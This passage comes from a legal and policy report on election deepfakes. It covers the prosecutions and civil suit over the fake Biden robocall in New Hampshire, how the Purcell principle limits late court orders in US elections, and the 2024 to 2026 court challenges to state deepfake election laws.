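New Hampshire announced criminal charges against Steven Kramer on the day the FCC proposed its fine (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). He faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each with a maximum of one year. The trial took place in June 2025, 17 months after the primary.

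Kramer admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Neither argument depended on the use of AI. The jury acquitted him on every count without giving reasons.

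A civil suit was more successful but no faster. The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that promotes voting, and three voters sued on 14 March 2024. They sued under two state laws on political calls, the federal robocall law and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

The plaintiffs also asked for a preliminary injunction against further calls. The judge refused on 27 March 2025, 14 months after the primary, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group representing them. The League of Women Voters says the judge refused because the plaintiffs were not in danger of irreparable harm and their request was not specific enough. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled in May 2025 and agreed to adopt measures against misleading robocalls.

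Kramer never appeared in court and apparently tried to avoid receiving the papers. A magistrate judge found him liable on all four claims (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). The acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different laws and a lower standard of proof. Each voter was entitled to $2,500 in damages, which the magistrate judge tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November 2025 the district judge entered judgment and permanently barred Kramer from organising similar calls nationwide.

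The result sets a weak precedent, though the League called it "critical". Because Kramer did not appear, the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations uncontested. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree.

### Whether existing law was enough

The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point*, published before the 2026 midterms, took the case as evidence that existing law was enough. The argument has some merit, since investigators identified Kramer with ordinary subpoenas, and the regulator and the civil court both relied on statutes that predate voice cloning. Prosecutors elsewhere have also used older laws. In June 2026 a former New York City Council candidate faced forgery charges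 over allegedly AI-generated endorsements and news articles, according to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026).

The prosecutors in the fake Biden call case lost. Most of the laws that did work against Kramer covered telephone calls and would not have applied if he had posted the same recording on Facebook. None of them led to an order before the vote.

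A law on deepfakes would not necessarily have done better. A statute protecting "candidates" could have met the same objection about Biden's status, and a new offence would not have brought the trial forward to the two days before the primary. It can also be difficult to prove that AI made the material. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, drew attention to this difficulty when reporting that a jury had acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in what the article calls the state's first deepfake prosecution. This was easier to prove in Kramer's case because he had admitted it.

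### Whether later penalties deter

Formella predicted that the FCC's fine would send "a strong deterrent signal". No known study has measured whether it did. Even if nobody made another call like Kramer's, that would not show that the fine deterred anyone, because nobody knows how many people considered making one.

Kramer's conduct suggests reasons to doubt that the threat of penalties would have deterred him. He thought the calls were untraceable, so he had little reason to fear a penalty. He also said afterwards that he wanted to provoke new regulation, and a prosecution brings useful publicity to someone with that aim. The only money a court is known to have ordered him to pay is $22,500 in civil damages, plus interest.

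The penalties probably had more effect on the companies. Lingo has to keep working with the FCC and other carriers, so it has good reason to pay a settlement and screen its customers. Screening could make the next fake robocall harder to send, even if its author does not fear a fine. But it does not stop other kinds of fakes, such as altered video. The Los Angeles County registrar reported that someone had used AI to alter footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary, according to the Washington Examiner.

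### What federal regulators decided about political advertising

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertising. The FEC declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation that its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology someone uses.

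That ban covers only candidates and their agents who falsely claim to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and anyone who falsely claims to speak for a candidate in order to raise money. A consultant acting alone, as Kramer said he was, would probably fall outside it. Enforcement is also slow, because federal law gives the accused 15 days to respond before the FEC can vote to pursue a complaint. In spring 2025 the FEC fell below the four members it needs to make rules or punish anyone.

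The FCC proposed in 2024 to make broadcasters disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements. It would not have banned such advertisements or covered social media, where the FCC has no comparable authority. A second proposal would have made callers disclose AI-generated voices at the start of a call. The FCC had adopted neither proposal when Donald Trump won the presidency, and its new chairman, Brendan Carr, had opposed the advertising rule. No final version of either is known as of late 2026. The 2024 ruling on robocalls still stands, so federal regulators have a clearer rule for a cloned voice in a phone call than for the same voice in a television advertisement.

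### Annulling an election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election on 6 December 2024, 12 days after the first round and two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate little known before the campaign, had unexpectedly come first. The court cited opaque use of digital technology (including AI), unequal treatment of candidates online and undeclared campaign funding, after intelligence documents had described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. The ruling did not depend on deepfakes. The annulment voided all first-round votes and halted a run-off in which Romanians abroad had already begun voting, and the country did not elect a president until May 2025.

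### Timeline of the New Hampshire case

| Event | New Hampshire, 2024 |
|---|---|
| First post | 21 January, about 18:15 (first calls; the last went out at 19:12) |
| Complaint | 22 January, 09:11, to the attorney general's office |
| Public warning | 22 January; exact hour not known |
| Polling | 23 January |
| Order | 6 February, cease-and-desist letters to Lingo and Life, 15 days after the complaint |
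| Removal | Not applicable; the calls had ended |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | 8 February |
| Civil suit | Filed 14 March 2024; preliminary injunction refused 27 March 2025; judgment November 2025 |
| Criminal case | Charges announced 23 May 2024; acquittal June 2025 |
| Lingo's settlement | August 2024, $1 million |
| Kramer's fine | Proposed 23 May 2024; final 30 September 2024; no payment known |

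## Why American federal courts hold back close to an election

American federal courts can decide an election case in days, and sometimes on the day of the hearing. Under the Purcell principle, however, they should ordinarily not change election rules shortly before an election. This principle mainly restricts orders to election officials. It has little effect on orders to people who post deepfakes, but the presumption against prior restraints protects them.

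### How a one-month limit grew

In November 2004, Arizona voters approved a law requiring proof of citizenship to register and identification to vote. Opponents sued in May 2006. A federal trial court refused in September to suspend the law, but an appeals court suspended it on 5 October, 33 days before the general election. On 20 October, in *Purcell v. Gonzalez*, the Supreme Court put the law back into force.

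Deschler (2026), in *Playing the Purcell Game*, finds three reasons for the Supreme Court's decision in *Purcell v. Gonzalez*. The appeals court had acted before the district court issued its findings, it had granted an order that the district court refused, and the election was close. The justices warned that court orders can themselves cause "voter confusion and consequent incentive to remain away from the polls", a risk that grows as the vote approaches. In later cases, only the closeness of the election mattered. In 2014, for example, the Supreme Court suspended an order about voting in Ohio that the district court itself had granted two months before the election.

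*Republican National Committee v. Democratic National Committee* arose from Wisconsin's primary of 7 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Five days before the vote, a federal judge allowed absentee ballots to count if they arrived by 13 April, even if posted after election day. On 6 April the Supreme Court ruled that ballots posted after election day could not count. The justices now usually cite this case for the rule that federal courts should not "alter the election rules on the eve of an election".

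The period became much longer in *Merrill v. Milligan* (2022). A district court had ordered Alabama to redraw its congressional map, which it found diluted Black residents' votes, 120 days before the primary. The Supreme Court granted a stay, meaning that it suspended the order during the appeal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote that challengers might still win a late change if they established at least that:

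- the merits were "entirely clearcut" in their favour;
- they would suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- they had not unduly delayed in going to court;
- officials could make the change before the election without significant cost, confusion or hardship.

The first condition is much harder to meet than the usual requirement of likely success. Only two justices signed the opinion, but the full Court has since used similar wording.

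In *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025), the Supreme Court stayed a district court's order blocking a new congressional map in Texas. The district court had found that legislators probably sorted voters by race. It issued the order 105 days before the primary and 350 days before the general election, but the Supreme Court majority held that the order had interfered in "an active primary campaign". The majority also thought Texas was likely to win on the merits.

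In *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), the Supreme Court stayed an order against another of Alabama's electoral maps, 77 days before a special primary. It added that states may make last-minute changes that federal courts may not.

*People Not Politicians v. Onder* (2026) concerned Missouri's electoral map. The state's highest court ruled on 3 September that the 2022 map still applied, but on 21 September, after absentee voting had begun, a federal appeals court ordered the state to use a newer one. The Supreme Court stayed that order four days later. It held that, so close to the election, it was enough to justify a stay that the challengers' case was "not entirely clearcut".

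In *Scanlan v. Coalition for Open Democracy* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the principle to official statements about voting. On 22 October it stayed orders that required New Hampshire officials to correct misleading guidance to voters.

| Case | Lower court's order | Next vote | Days between | Supreme Court's stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, voter identification | 5 October 2006 | 7 November 2006 | 33 | 20 October 2006 |
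| Wisconsin, absentee ballots | 2 April 2020 | 7 April 2020 (primary) | 5 | 6 April 2020 |
| Alabama, first map | 24 January 2022 | 24 May 2022 (primary) | 120 | 7 February 2022 |
| Texas, map | 18 November 2025 | 3 March 2026 (primary) | 105 | 4 December 2025 |
| Alabama, later map | 26 May 2026 | 11 August 2026 (special primary) | 77 | 2 June 2026 |
| Missouri, map | 21 September 2026 | 3 November 2026 | 43 | 25 September 2026 |
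| New Hampshire, voter guidance | 2 and 5 October 2026 | 3 November 2026 | 32 and 29 | 22 October 2026 |

### The case for waiting, and its critics

If a court changes a rule and a higher court changes it back, voters may not know what to bring or where to go. Officials also need time to print ballots, prepare machines and train poll workers. In Missouri, officials had already mailed ballots based on the 2022 map, and an association of local election officials told the appeals court that switching maps was "practically impossible". Kavanaugh made the same point about Alabama in 2022, doubting that even "heroic efforts" by officials would avoid chaos.

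Richard Hasen, the law professor who named the principle, argued in *Reining in the Purcell Principle* (2016) that how close an election is should be one factor in the usual test for emergency orders, not a separate rule. Other critics want to abolish the principle. Deschler accepts that some cut-off is sensible, since no court should redraw districts the day before a vote, and considers about a month reasonable. But he objects that courts have stretched it, partly by counting back from registration deadlines or the start of absentee voting. He advises challengers to ask the judge early in a case to set the last date on which a change would still be possible.

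Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in the Texas case, argued that the principle gives legislatures an incentive to change election rules too late for courts to block them. Texas enacted its map in late August 2025. The challengers had asked for an injunction before the governor signed it, and the district court ruled less than three months after it became law. If that ruling came too late, Kagan wrote, the principle "gives every State the opportunity to hold an unlawful election". Alito replied that Texas needed certainty about which map would apply.

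Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote in August 2026 that the Court's use of the principle looked consistent only in which party benefited. One of his examples was Alabama, where the justices cleared the way for a new map in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Sidestep Principle of Avoiding Election Eve Changes* reported that they did so about a week before the primary, after some people had voted. The state then held the primary again in four districts, and the votes already cast there for Congress did not count.

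The Court answers that the principle restrains federal judges but leaves states free to change their own rules. This explains some of the apparent inconsistency, but it weakens the argument that the principle prevents voter confusion, because a late change by a legislature can confuse voters just as much. Federalism, the division of power between the states and the national government, is a better justification. Vladeck finds that reading persuasive and credits it to Casey Schmidt, who proposed it in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2024. The Missouri ruling, which came a few weeks after Vladeck's article, also fits the partisan explanation poorly, since it kept a map that the state's Republican legislature had tried to replace.

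### Orders to take down a fake

An order to delete a deepfake doesn't change ballots, deadlines, districts or polling places. It requires nothing of election officials, and voters who never hear of it can vote as before. According to Vladeck, every Supreme Court decision applying the principle in its first 20 years concerned an order against a state or local rule. A candidate suing over a deepfake would instead seek an order against a private person or a platform.

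A defendant could still argue that a late order interferes with the campaign, and a judge might consider this when weighing the public interest. The argument is particularly weak when the fake gives false information about voting, as Steve Kramer's robocall did. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone in the New Hampshire guidance case, wrote that an injunction against misrepresenting election rules does not add to public confusion but "prevents that very problem".

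The principle does not bind state courts. New York's highest court held in 2022 that it "does not limit state judicial authority". It therefore does not apply when a candidate sues in state court under a state deepfake law, such as Arizona's, which sets a two-day deadline for a ruling.

The serious obstacle in either kind of court is the law of prior restraint. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court lifted an injunction that had stopped a Chicago neighbourhood group from handing out leaflets that accused an estate agent of exploiting racial fears to win business. The justices held that anyone seeking such an order carries a heavy burden, and that the agent's wish to be free of public criticism did not meet it.

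In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices refused to treat all false statements as unprotected speech. A candidate must therefore prove more than that a video is false, such as that it is defamatory or fraudulent.

Wrongly silencing a speaker also does more harm close to an election, because someone silenced on the last weekend cannot make up the lost time before the vote. When the video might be satire and the evidence is thin, a judge has good reason to refuse to block it.

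### Orders to officials to repair the damage

Suppose a recording in the cloned voice of a county election director tells people on election morning that their polling place has closed. Deleting the recording would not help those who had already gone home. A court might instead order officials to keep the polls open later, send corrections or accept late ballots. These remedies change what officials must do, so the Purcell principle applies directly.

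In the Wisconsin case, the closest parallel, the Supreme Court refused to give voters extra days to mail their absentee ballots, even though they had not caused the pandemic or the ballot backlog. An order extending polling hours on election day would come later than any order in the table above.

Under Kavanaugh's conditions, challengers who sued within hours of the fake could easily show that they had not delayed. Whether the change was feasible would depend on whether poll workers could stay and officials could tell voters in time. The hardest condition to meet would be a clearcut case on the merits, because the Constitution mainly restrains governments and here a private person would have caused the harm. The challengers would need a federal law that entitled them to a remedy from officials who had done nothing wrong.

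Judges sometimes extend voting hours. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, people who vote in a federal election only because of such an extension must use provisional ballots. Officials keep these ballots separate from the others, so a higher court can exclude them if it decides that the extension was unlawful. A state court is often the better place to request an extension, because the federal principle against intervening close to an election does not apply there.

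A higher court may block even an order to publish a correction. In the New Hampshire case, a district judge held three days of hearings on the secretary of state's guidance about newly amended rules for registration and the receipt of ballots. The judge found the guidance misleading at best and ordered the secretary to make his public statements match the law. The order changed no rule, as Jackson pointed out. The Supreme Court stayed it anyway, because the judge had not given a reason for departing from the Purcell principle.

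The comparison with a deepfake is imperfect because New Hampshire was defending its own guidance. Officials who have been impersonated will usually want to correct the record, and they can do so without a court order. New Hampshire's attorney general warned voters about the fake Biden call on the day he received the complaint. The ruling matters most when officials issue a misleading correction or refuse to issue one.

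### Orders suspending a state's deepfake law

A federal order that suspends a deepfake law in the middle of a campaign closely resembles the one in *Purcell*, because both stop a state from applying its own election law. The state can argue that campaigns have already planned their advertising around the statute. Here the *Purcell* principle helps the candidate shown in a fake, because it favours keeping the law in force until after the vote.

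Opponents of the law can fairly reply that people can vote without knowing the rules on campaign videos, and that suspending those rules does not require officials to reprint a ballot or retrain anyone. The Supreme Court has also treated even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm. Kagan's warning about Texas applies here too, since a legislature could pass an unconstitutional ban in late summer and enforce it through one election before any court stopped it.

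The principle has not reliably protected these laws. One federal judge suspended most of a California deepfake law 34 days before the 2024 presidential election, and another limited Montana's in September 2026. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on whether the principle covers such laws, so a state that raises the argument cannot count on it succeeding.

### The race over mail ballots in 2026

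Federal courts can act within days when they choose to. When Texas asked the Supreme Court on 21 November 2025 to suspend the order against its map, the Court paused the order that same day while it considered the request, according to SCOTUSblog. In Missouri, a district judge issued a temporary restraining order on the evening of 8 September 2026, and the Supreme Court stayed it two days later.

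The Supreme Court decided the dispute over mail ballots 18 days after the first order against the Postal Service's final rule. President Donald Trump had directed the Postal Service in spring 2026 to propose a rule on ballot mail, and it issued the final version in late August. As Justice Alito described the rule in *United States Postal Service v. California* (2026), envelopes had to carry an election logo and a barcode unique to each voter, and be scannable by high-speed equipment. States had to submit their envelope designs for review and upload information about voters. The Postal Service would return mailings that did not comply.

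A letter from the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, Sauer (2026), dates most of the steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days before the midterms |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | A district judge in Massachusetts issues a temporary restraining order against the rule | 68 |
| 3 September | The government asks the Supreme Court to suspend the order | 61 |
| 4 September | The judge replaces it with a preliminary injunction; the government appeals that evening | 60 |
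| 5 September | The government asks the appeals court for a stay | 59 |
| 6 September | The government applies to the Supreme Court again | 58 |
| 14 September | The Supreme Court refuses a stay | 50 |

The challengers had first sued about five months earlier, within days of the president's directive, and they knew who the defendant was and roughly what the rule would contain. On 24 August the Supreme Court stayed an earlier injunction in the dispute because that suit was premature. By the time the final rule appeared, the lawyers and the judge already knew most of the arguments, whereas a candidate who has just discovered a deepfake has had no such preparation.

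The case also raised whether the Purcell principle protects federal rules. Vladeck argued before the ruling that it should not. When federal courts decline to block a late state rule, voters can still challenge it in state court, but state courts generally cannot issue orders against the federal government. If federal courts held back too, nobody could stop an unlawful federal rule in time. He added that the government should not be able to argue that one suit came too early and the next too late.

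The majority refused the stay in three sentences and did not mention the Purcell principle. Kavanaugh agreed with the result because state and local officials lacked the time to apply the rule properly. He relied on administrative law, which forbids arbitrary action by agencies. Vladeck (2026), in *250. What We Learned from USPS v. California*, suggested that this may have spared Kavanaugh from explaining why the Purcell principle did not favour the government. If Congress or an agency ever adopted a federal rule on deepfakes, it is therefore unsettled whether the principle would protect that rule from a challenge close to an election.

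### The advertisements a judge stopped four days before the midterms

On Sunday 11 October 2026, a federal judge ordered Trump to cancel any remaining taxpayer-funded television commercials promoting his political message (ABC News, *Judge orders the Trump administration to cancel taxpayer-funded promotional TV ads*, 2026). *Judge halts Trump administration's taxpayer-funded ads* (Falconer, 2026) described the block as temporary.

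A second order followed on Friday 30 October, four days before the vote. Mollman (2026) reported in *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms* that Judge Jennifer Rochon, of the federal district court in Manhattan, heard arguments and ruled the same day. She ordered the government to immediately remove three advertisements from its websites and social media accounts, and barred it from distributing them through authorised third parties.

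In one of the videos, Trump spoke from the Oval Office and told viewers that they would each get $5,000 if the Republicans won and that there would be an economic depression if the Democrats won. Another attacked Democrats for voting against part of his agenda, and the third criticised candidates associated with the Democratic Socialists of America. Rochon found all three "purely partisan" and likely to breach a federal ban on spending public money on publicity or propaganda. She refused to block several other advertisements in the case. A White House spokesperson called the decision a "lawless order".

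Rochon had to decide whether the government could lawfully pay for the videos, not whether anything in them was false. The First Amendment protects people from the government and does not give an agency the right to spend money in a way that Congress has forbidden. The order was therefore not a prior restraint on a private speaker. It also did not change any voting rule, so the main concern behind the Purcell principle did not arise.

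The practical obstacles were also smaller than in a typical deepfake case, because the defendant was known, had a lawyer in the courtroom, and could delete the videos from its own accounts without a platform's help.

If a private political committee had paid for the same three videos, the ban on spending public money would not have applied. Calling them partisan would have strengthened the committee's defence, because the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. A candidate would have needed to prove defamation or some other legal wrong, and then justify an order before trial. The same applies to supporters who saved the government's videos and reposted them on their own accounts.

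## State deepfake election laws in American courts, 2024 to 2026

State legislatures have tried to give candidates a faster remedy against deepfakes than an ordinary defamation suit. In October 2026 Walker reported that about 31 states had such laws, using a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) had reported 29 in August. The difference may come from how California and Hawaii were counted, since courts had struck down laws there.

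So far, people who make political deepfakes have had more success challenging these laws than candidates have had using them. Between October 2024 and September 2026, federal judges blocked or struck down four of the laws, though some of the rulings apply only to the people who sued. No candidate is known to have used one of the laws to get a deepfake removed before voting.

### How the laws are meant to work quickly

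Most of the laws apply only for a set period before a vote. Texas covers 30 days and Colorado covers 90 days before a general election. California's AB 2839, which banned some deceptive election content, covered 120 days. Maryland's ban applies all year, according to Axios.

A law that applies only for a short period before an election restricts less speech and is easier to defend, but it doesn't cover earlier fakes. An AI video showing the Colorado senator Cathy Kipp as a grocery cashier appeared in June 2026. She complained on 5 August, 90 days before the election, when the video had been online for at least five weeks. Hers was the first complaint to fall within the period the law covers, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state's deepfake disclosure law*.

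AB 2839 let an unusually wide group of people sue. Candidates, campaign committees, election officials and anyone who had seen or heard the content could ask for an injunction, so a case could begin before the candidate knew about the fake. Plaintiffs still had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, the same high standard that Arizona uses.

California also required its courts to hear these cases before most other civil cases, and New York gives its deepfake cases similar priority. Neither state set a deadline for the ruling. Arizona set a two-day deadline, but its judges can usually only declare that a recording is an impersonation.

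A second California law, AB 2655, instead required large platforms to answer a user's report within 36 hours and remove prohibited content within 72. A candidate who received no answer within 36 hours, or disagreed with the answer, could go to court. Even full compliance might have achieved little. Based on the half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu cite, a Facebook post gets almost all of its views within 72 hours, and an Instagram post gets about 92%.

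### Ohio's fast panel for political lies

Ohio tried to rule quickly on campaign falsehoods long before deepfakes existed. State law made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a candidate, and anyone could complain to the Ohio Elections Commission. When a complaint arrived in the 90 days before a general election, a panel of commissioners had to hold a hearing, generally within two business days. The panel decided only whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe someone had broken the law. The full commission was then supposed to hold its own hearing within ten days.

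In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The accusation rested on his vote for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The billboard company refused to display the advertisement after Driehaus's lawyer threatened it with legal action. Driehaus complained to the commission on 4 October, 29 days before the election.

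Ten days later the panel voted two to one that there was probable cause. The two sides agreed to postpone the full hearing until after the election. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the accusation was false. But voters had already seen an official finding against the group, and the billboard never went up.

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could challenge the Ohio law, without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The justices cited a warning from Ohio's attorney general that people could time complaints to disrupt an opponent's campaign, knowing the final decision would come after the vote. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016. It noted that even an expedited case might not finish before the election, and that the commission had no way to screen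 out frivolous complaints.

Under deepfake laws, too, a court or regulator that rules within two days has little time to test the evidence, and voters may treat its preliminary finding as final. If it takes longer, its decision may come too late to help.

### California's two laws

California's laws followed a video by Christopher Kohls, who posts political content under the name "Mr Reagan". On 26 July 2024 he published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody in the title. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it the same day, and his post drew over 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal.

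Newsom signed both laws on 17 September, 49 days before the presidential election, and Kohls sued the same day. AB 2839 took effect immediately because the legislature had declared it urgent. AB 2655 was not due to take effect until January 2025, according to the Attorney General of California's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), so it could not have affected that election.

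The state filed its defence on 23 September. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 without oral argument on 2 October, 15 days after Kohls had sued and 34 days before the election. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He left in force only a rule requiring audio recordings to carry a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and at two-minute intervals.

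California still had a separate law requiring candidates and political action committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). But without AB 2839, the state had no broad ban on private individuals cloning a candidate's voice.

The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, joined Kohls's challenge to AB 2839. Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, relying on Section 230. He ruled against AB 2839 on 29 August, this time including the audio rule. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) permanently bars the state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs. Anyone else the state sued under that law could make the same arguments, but another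 district judge would not have to follow Mendez's ruling.

### The free-speech case against the laws

Mendez accepted that deepfakes can threaten elections, citing the fake Biden call in New Hampshire as an example, but he objected to California's method. AB 2839 restricted speech because of its content, so it had to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law. The state had to show that the law served a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest.

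The Supreme Court held in the case about military medals that the First Amendment protects many false statements. States can punish defamation and fraud, but both normally require that someone was harmed. AB 2839 applied to deceptive content "reasonably likely" to damage a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, even if it had damaged neither. Mendez also thought that letting any viewer sue would invite malicious cases. Both provisions could have let courts act sooner, but they made the law harder to defend.

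AB 2839 also treated deepfakes differently depending on whom they helped, since one that made a candidate look corrupt could break the law but one that made the same candidate look heroic could not. American courts call this viewpoint discrimination and almost never allow it. A legislature could avoid the objection by covering flattering deepfakes too, but the law would then restrict more speech.

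The law was also hard to apply to satire. In 2024, California said that a voter could have believed Kohls's Harris video was real, but in 2025 it argued that his videos were parodies and therefore outside the law. At the August 2025 hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video. Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was too vague. The state's inability to classify the best-known example a year after it appeared also shows how difficult a quick ruling would be.

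The law allowed satire if it carried a label for the full length of the video, in text as large as the largest other text on screen. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke".

The two rulings differ on whether a smaller label would be lawful. In 2024 Mendez suggested that a narrow enough labelling rule might survive, but in 2025 he applied strict scrutiny to the labels required on satire and rejected the state's offer to drop the size requirement. The later ruling threatens laws in many other states, since most deepfake laws require disclosure.

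Mendez's preferred remedy was counter-speech, or answering a falsehood publicly instead of suppressing it. The plaintiffs' expert said that Community Notes and Grok, the AI chatbot on X, already did this on a large scale. Mendez also listed public education and existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement, and found that California had not shown these would fail.

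### The states' best reply

California argued that AB 2839 reached only people who knowingly distributed deceptive content with malice. The state also argued that deepfakes differ from ordinary lies because they look like authentic records of real events. A candidate who denies a convincing video has to persuade people not to trust what they think they saw, rather than just contradict a rival's written accusation.

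The states' strongest argument is that counter-speech takes time. California's expert told the court that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Research on the half-lives of posts supports this for fast platforms such as X, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that even a prompt warning leaves some of the damage.

Mendez's 2024 order quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's defence of counter-speech in *Whitney v. California* (1927). Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood is more speech if there is "time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies". Counter-speech and defamation suits are less restrictive than a ban, but a fake released on the eve of an election may not leave time for counter-speech, and a defamation suit would end months after the vote.

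The length of the period AB 2839 covered undermined this argument. A candidate has plenty of time to answer a video that appears four months before the vote, and some of the law's provisions applied for 60 days after it. A ban limited to the last few days would fit the argument about time much better.

Mendez suggested narrower laws. A state could ban only false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or only lies that actually interfere with voters. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates harmed by unprotected false speech. A ban on lies about voting procedure could have covered the fake Biden call, but not the Slovak clip. A politician falsely depicted as planning to buy votes would still need to prove defamation or another existing legal wrong.

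### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's law has survived because the first challenge failed on procedural grounds. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued on 27 September 2024. A district judge refused a preliminary injunction on 10 January 2025. She found that Kohls could not challenge the law because it covers only material that a reasonable person would take for real, and his labelled parodies did not qualify. She found that Franson could challenge it, but that waiting 16 months after the law passed suggested she did not urgently need protection. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the refusal on 9 February 2026 without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

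The Minnesota judge had also thrown out one of the state's expert statements on the dangers of deepfakes because it cited articles that an AI model had invented. X Corp. sued separately in April 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech and conflicts with Section 230. No ruling in that case is known, and Axios still listed Minnesota's ban as active in August 2026.

The Babylon Bee won again in Hawaii, where it sued with a resident, Dawn O'Brien. Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February of an election year until election day and covered people who distributed deceptive material recklessly. A federal judge permanently blocked it in early 2026, according to State and Federal Communications' *Hawaii's Election Deepfake Law Struck Down* (2026). The judge's reasoning closely followed Mendez's. The judge objected that the law made speakers guess how much risk of harm their content posed, and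 suggested voter education and defamation suits as alternatives.

Montana's case began when Accountability in State Government, a political committee, mailed voters flyers with AI-altered pictures of state legislators wearing oversized pronoun buttons and pride flags. Montana's law restricts such material in the 60 days before voting begins and requires disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Three candidates complained to Christopher Gallus, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices.

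AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* dates one of these complaints to 20 April 2026. Gallus's office wrote to the committee nine days later to say it was investigating. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued on 6 May but did not ask for a preliminary injunction until 17 July.

On 20 August, the day before the hearing, Gallus told the court that the pictures were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. The committee's lawyers called the timing "difficult to ignore" in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), and suspected that the state wanted to avoid a ruling. The complaints had remained open for months, although Gallus eventually concluded that he needed no further facts.

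Judge Susan Watters held that Gallus's promise did not end the dispute, and blocked enforcement on 16 September, 48 days before the midterms. Her order protects only Bartel and the committee. She cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. Montana could therefore still enforce its law against everyone else during the campaign.

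More challenges are likely. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, published a complaint in August against parts of New Mexico's campaign law. Its outcome is not known.

### Whether any state invoked the Purcell principle

No state is known to have used the Purcell principle to defend a deepfake law. California's 2024 brief does not list *Purcell v. Gonzalez* among the cases it cites, and Mendez's order does not mention it.

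California would have struggled to invoke the principle, because it had changed its own rules 49 days before the vote and the injunction mostly restored the rules that had applied two weeks earlier. Montana had a stronger case for invoking it, because it had passed its law in 2025 and had already begun investigating complaints under it. AI Challenge Watch's summary of the ruling does not mention the principle, but Montana's lawyers may still have raised it. The Minnesota decision had an effect similar to applying the principle, since it left the law in place, but it depended on Franson's delay rather than the date of the election.

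### What candidates achieved with the laws

No court order under a state deepfake law is known to have removed a fake before the vote, in the 2026 midterms or any earlier election. Trial courts do not publish every short order, so one could have gone unreported.

Kipp's complaint in Colorado went furthest. The secretary of state's office decided on 19 August to investigate, and the video was still online five days later. In September the office's Elections Division concluded that the Independence Institute, the think tank that posted the video, had "failed to include the clear and conspicuous disclaimer required by law". The video's only notice was a small joke about human cashiers, visible for about three seconds.

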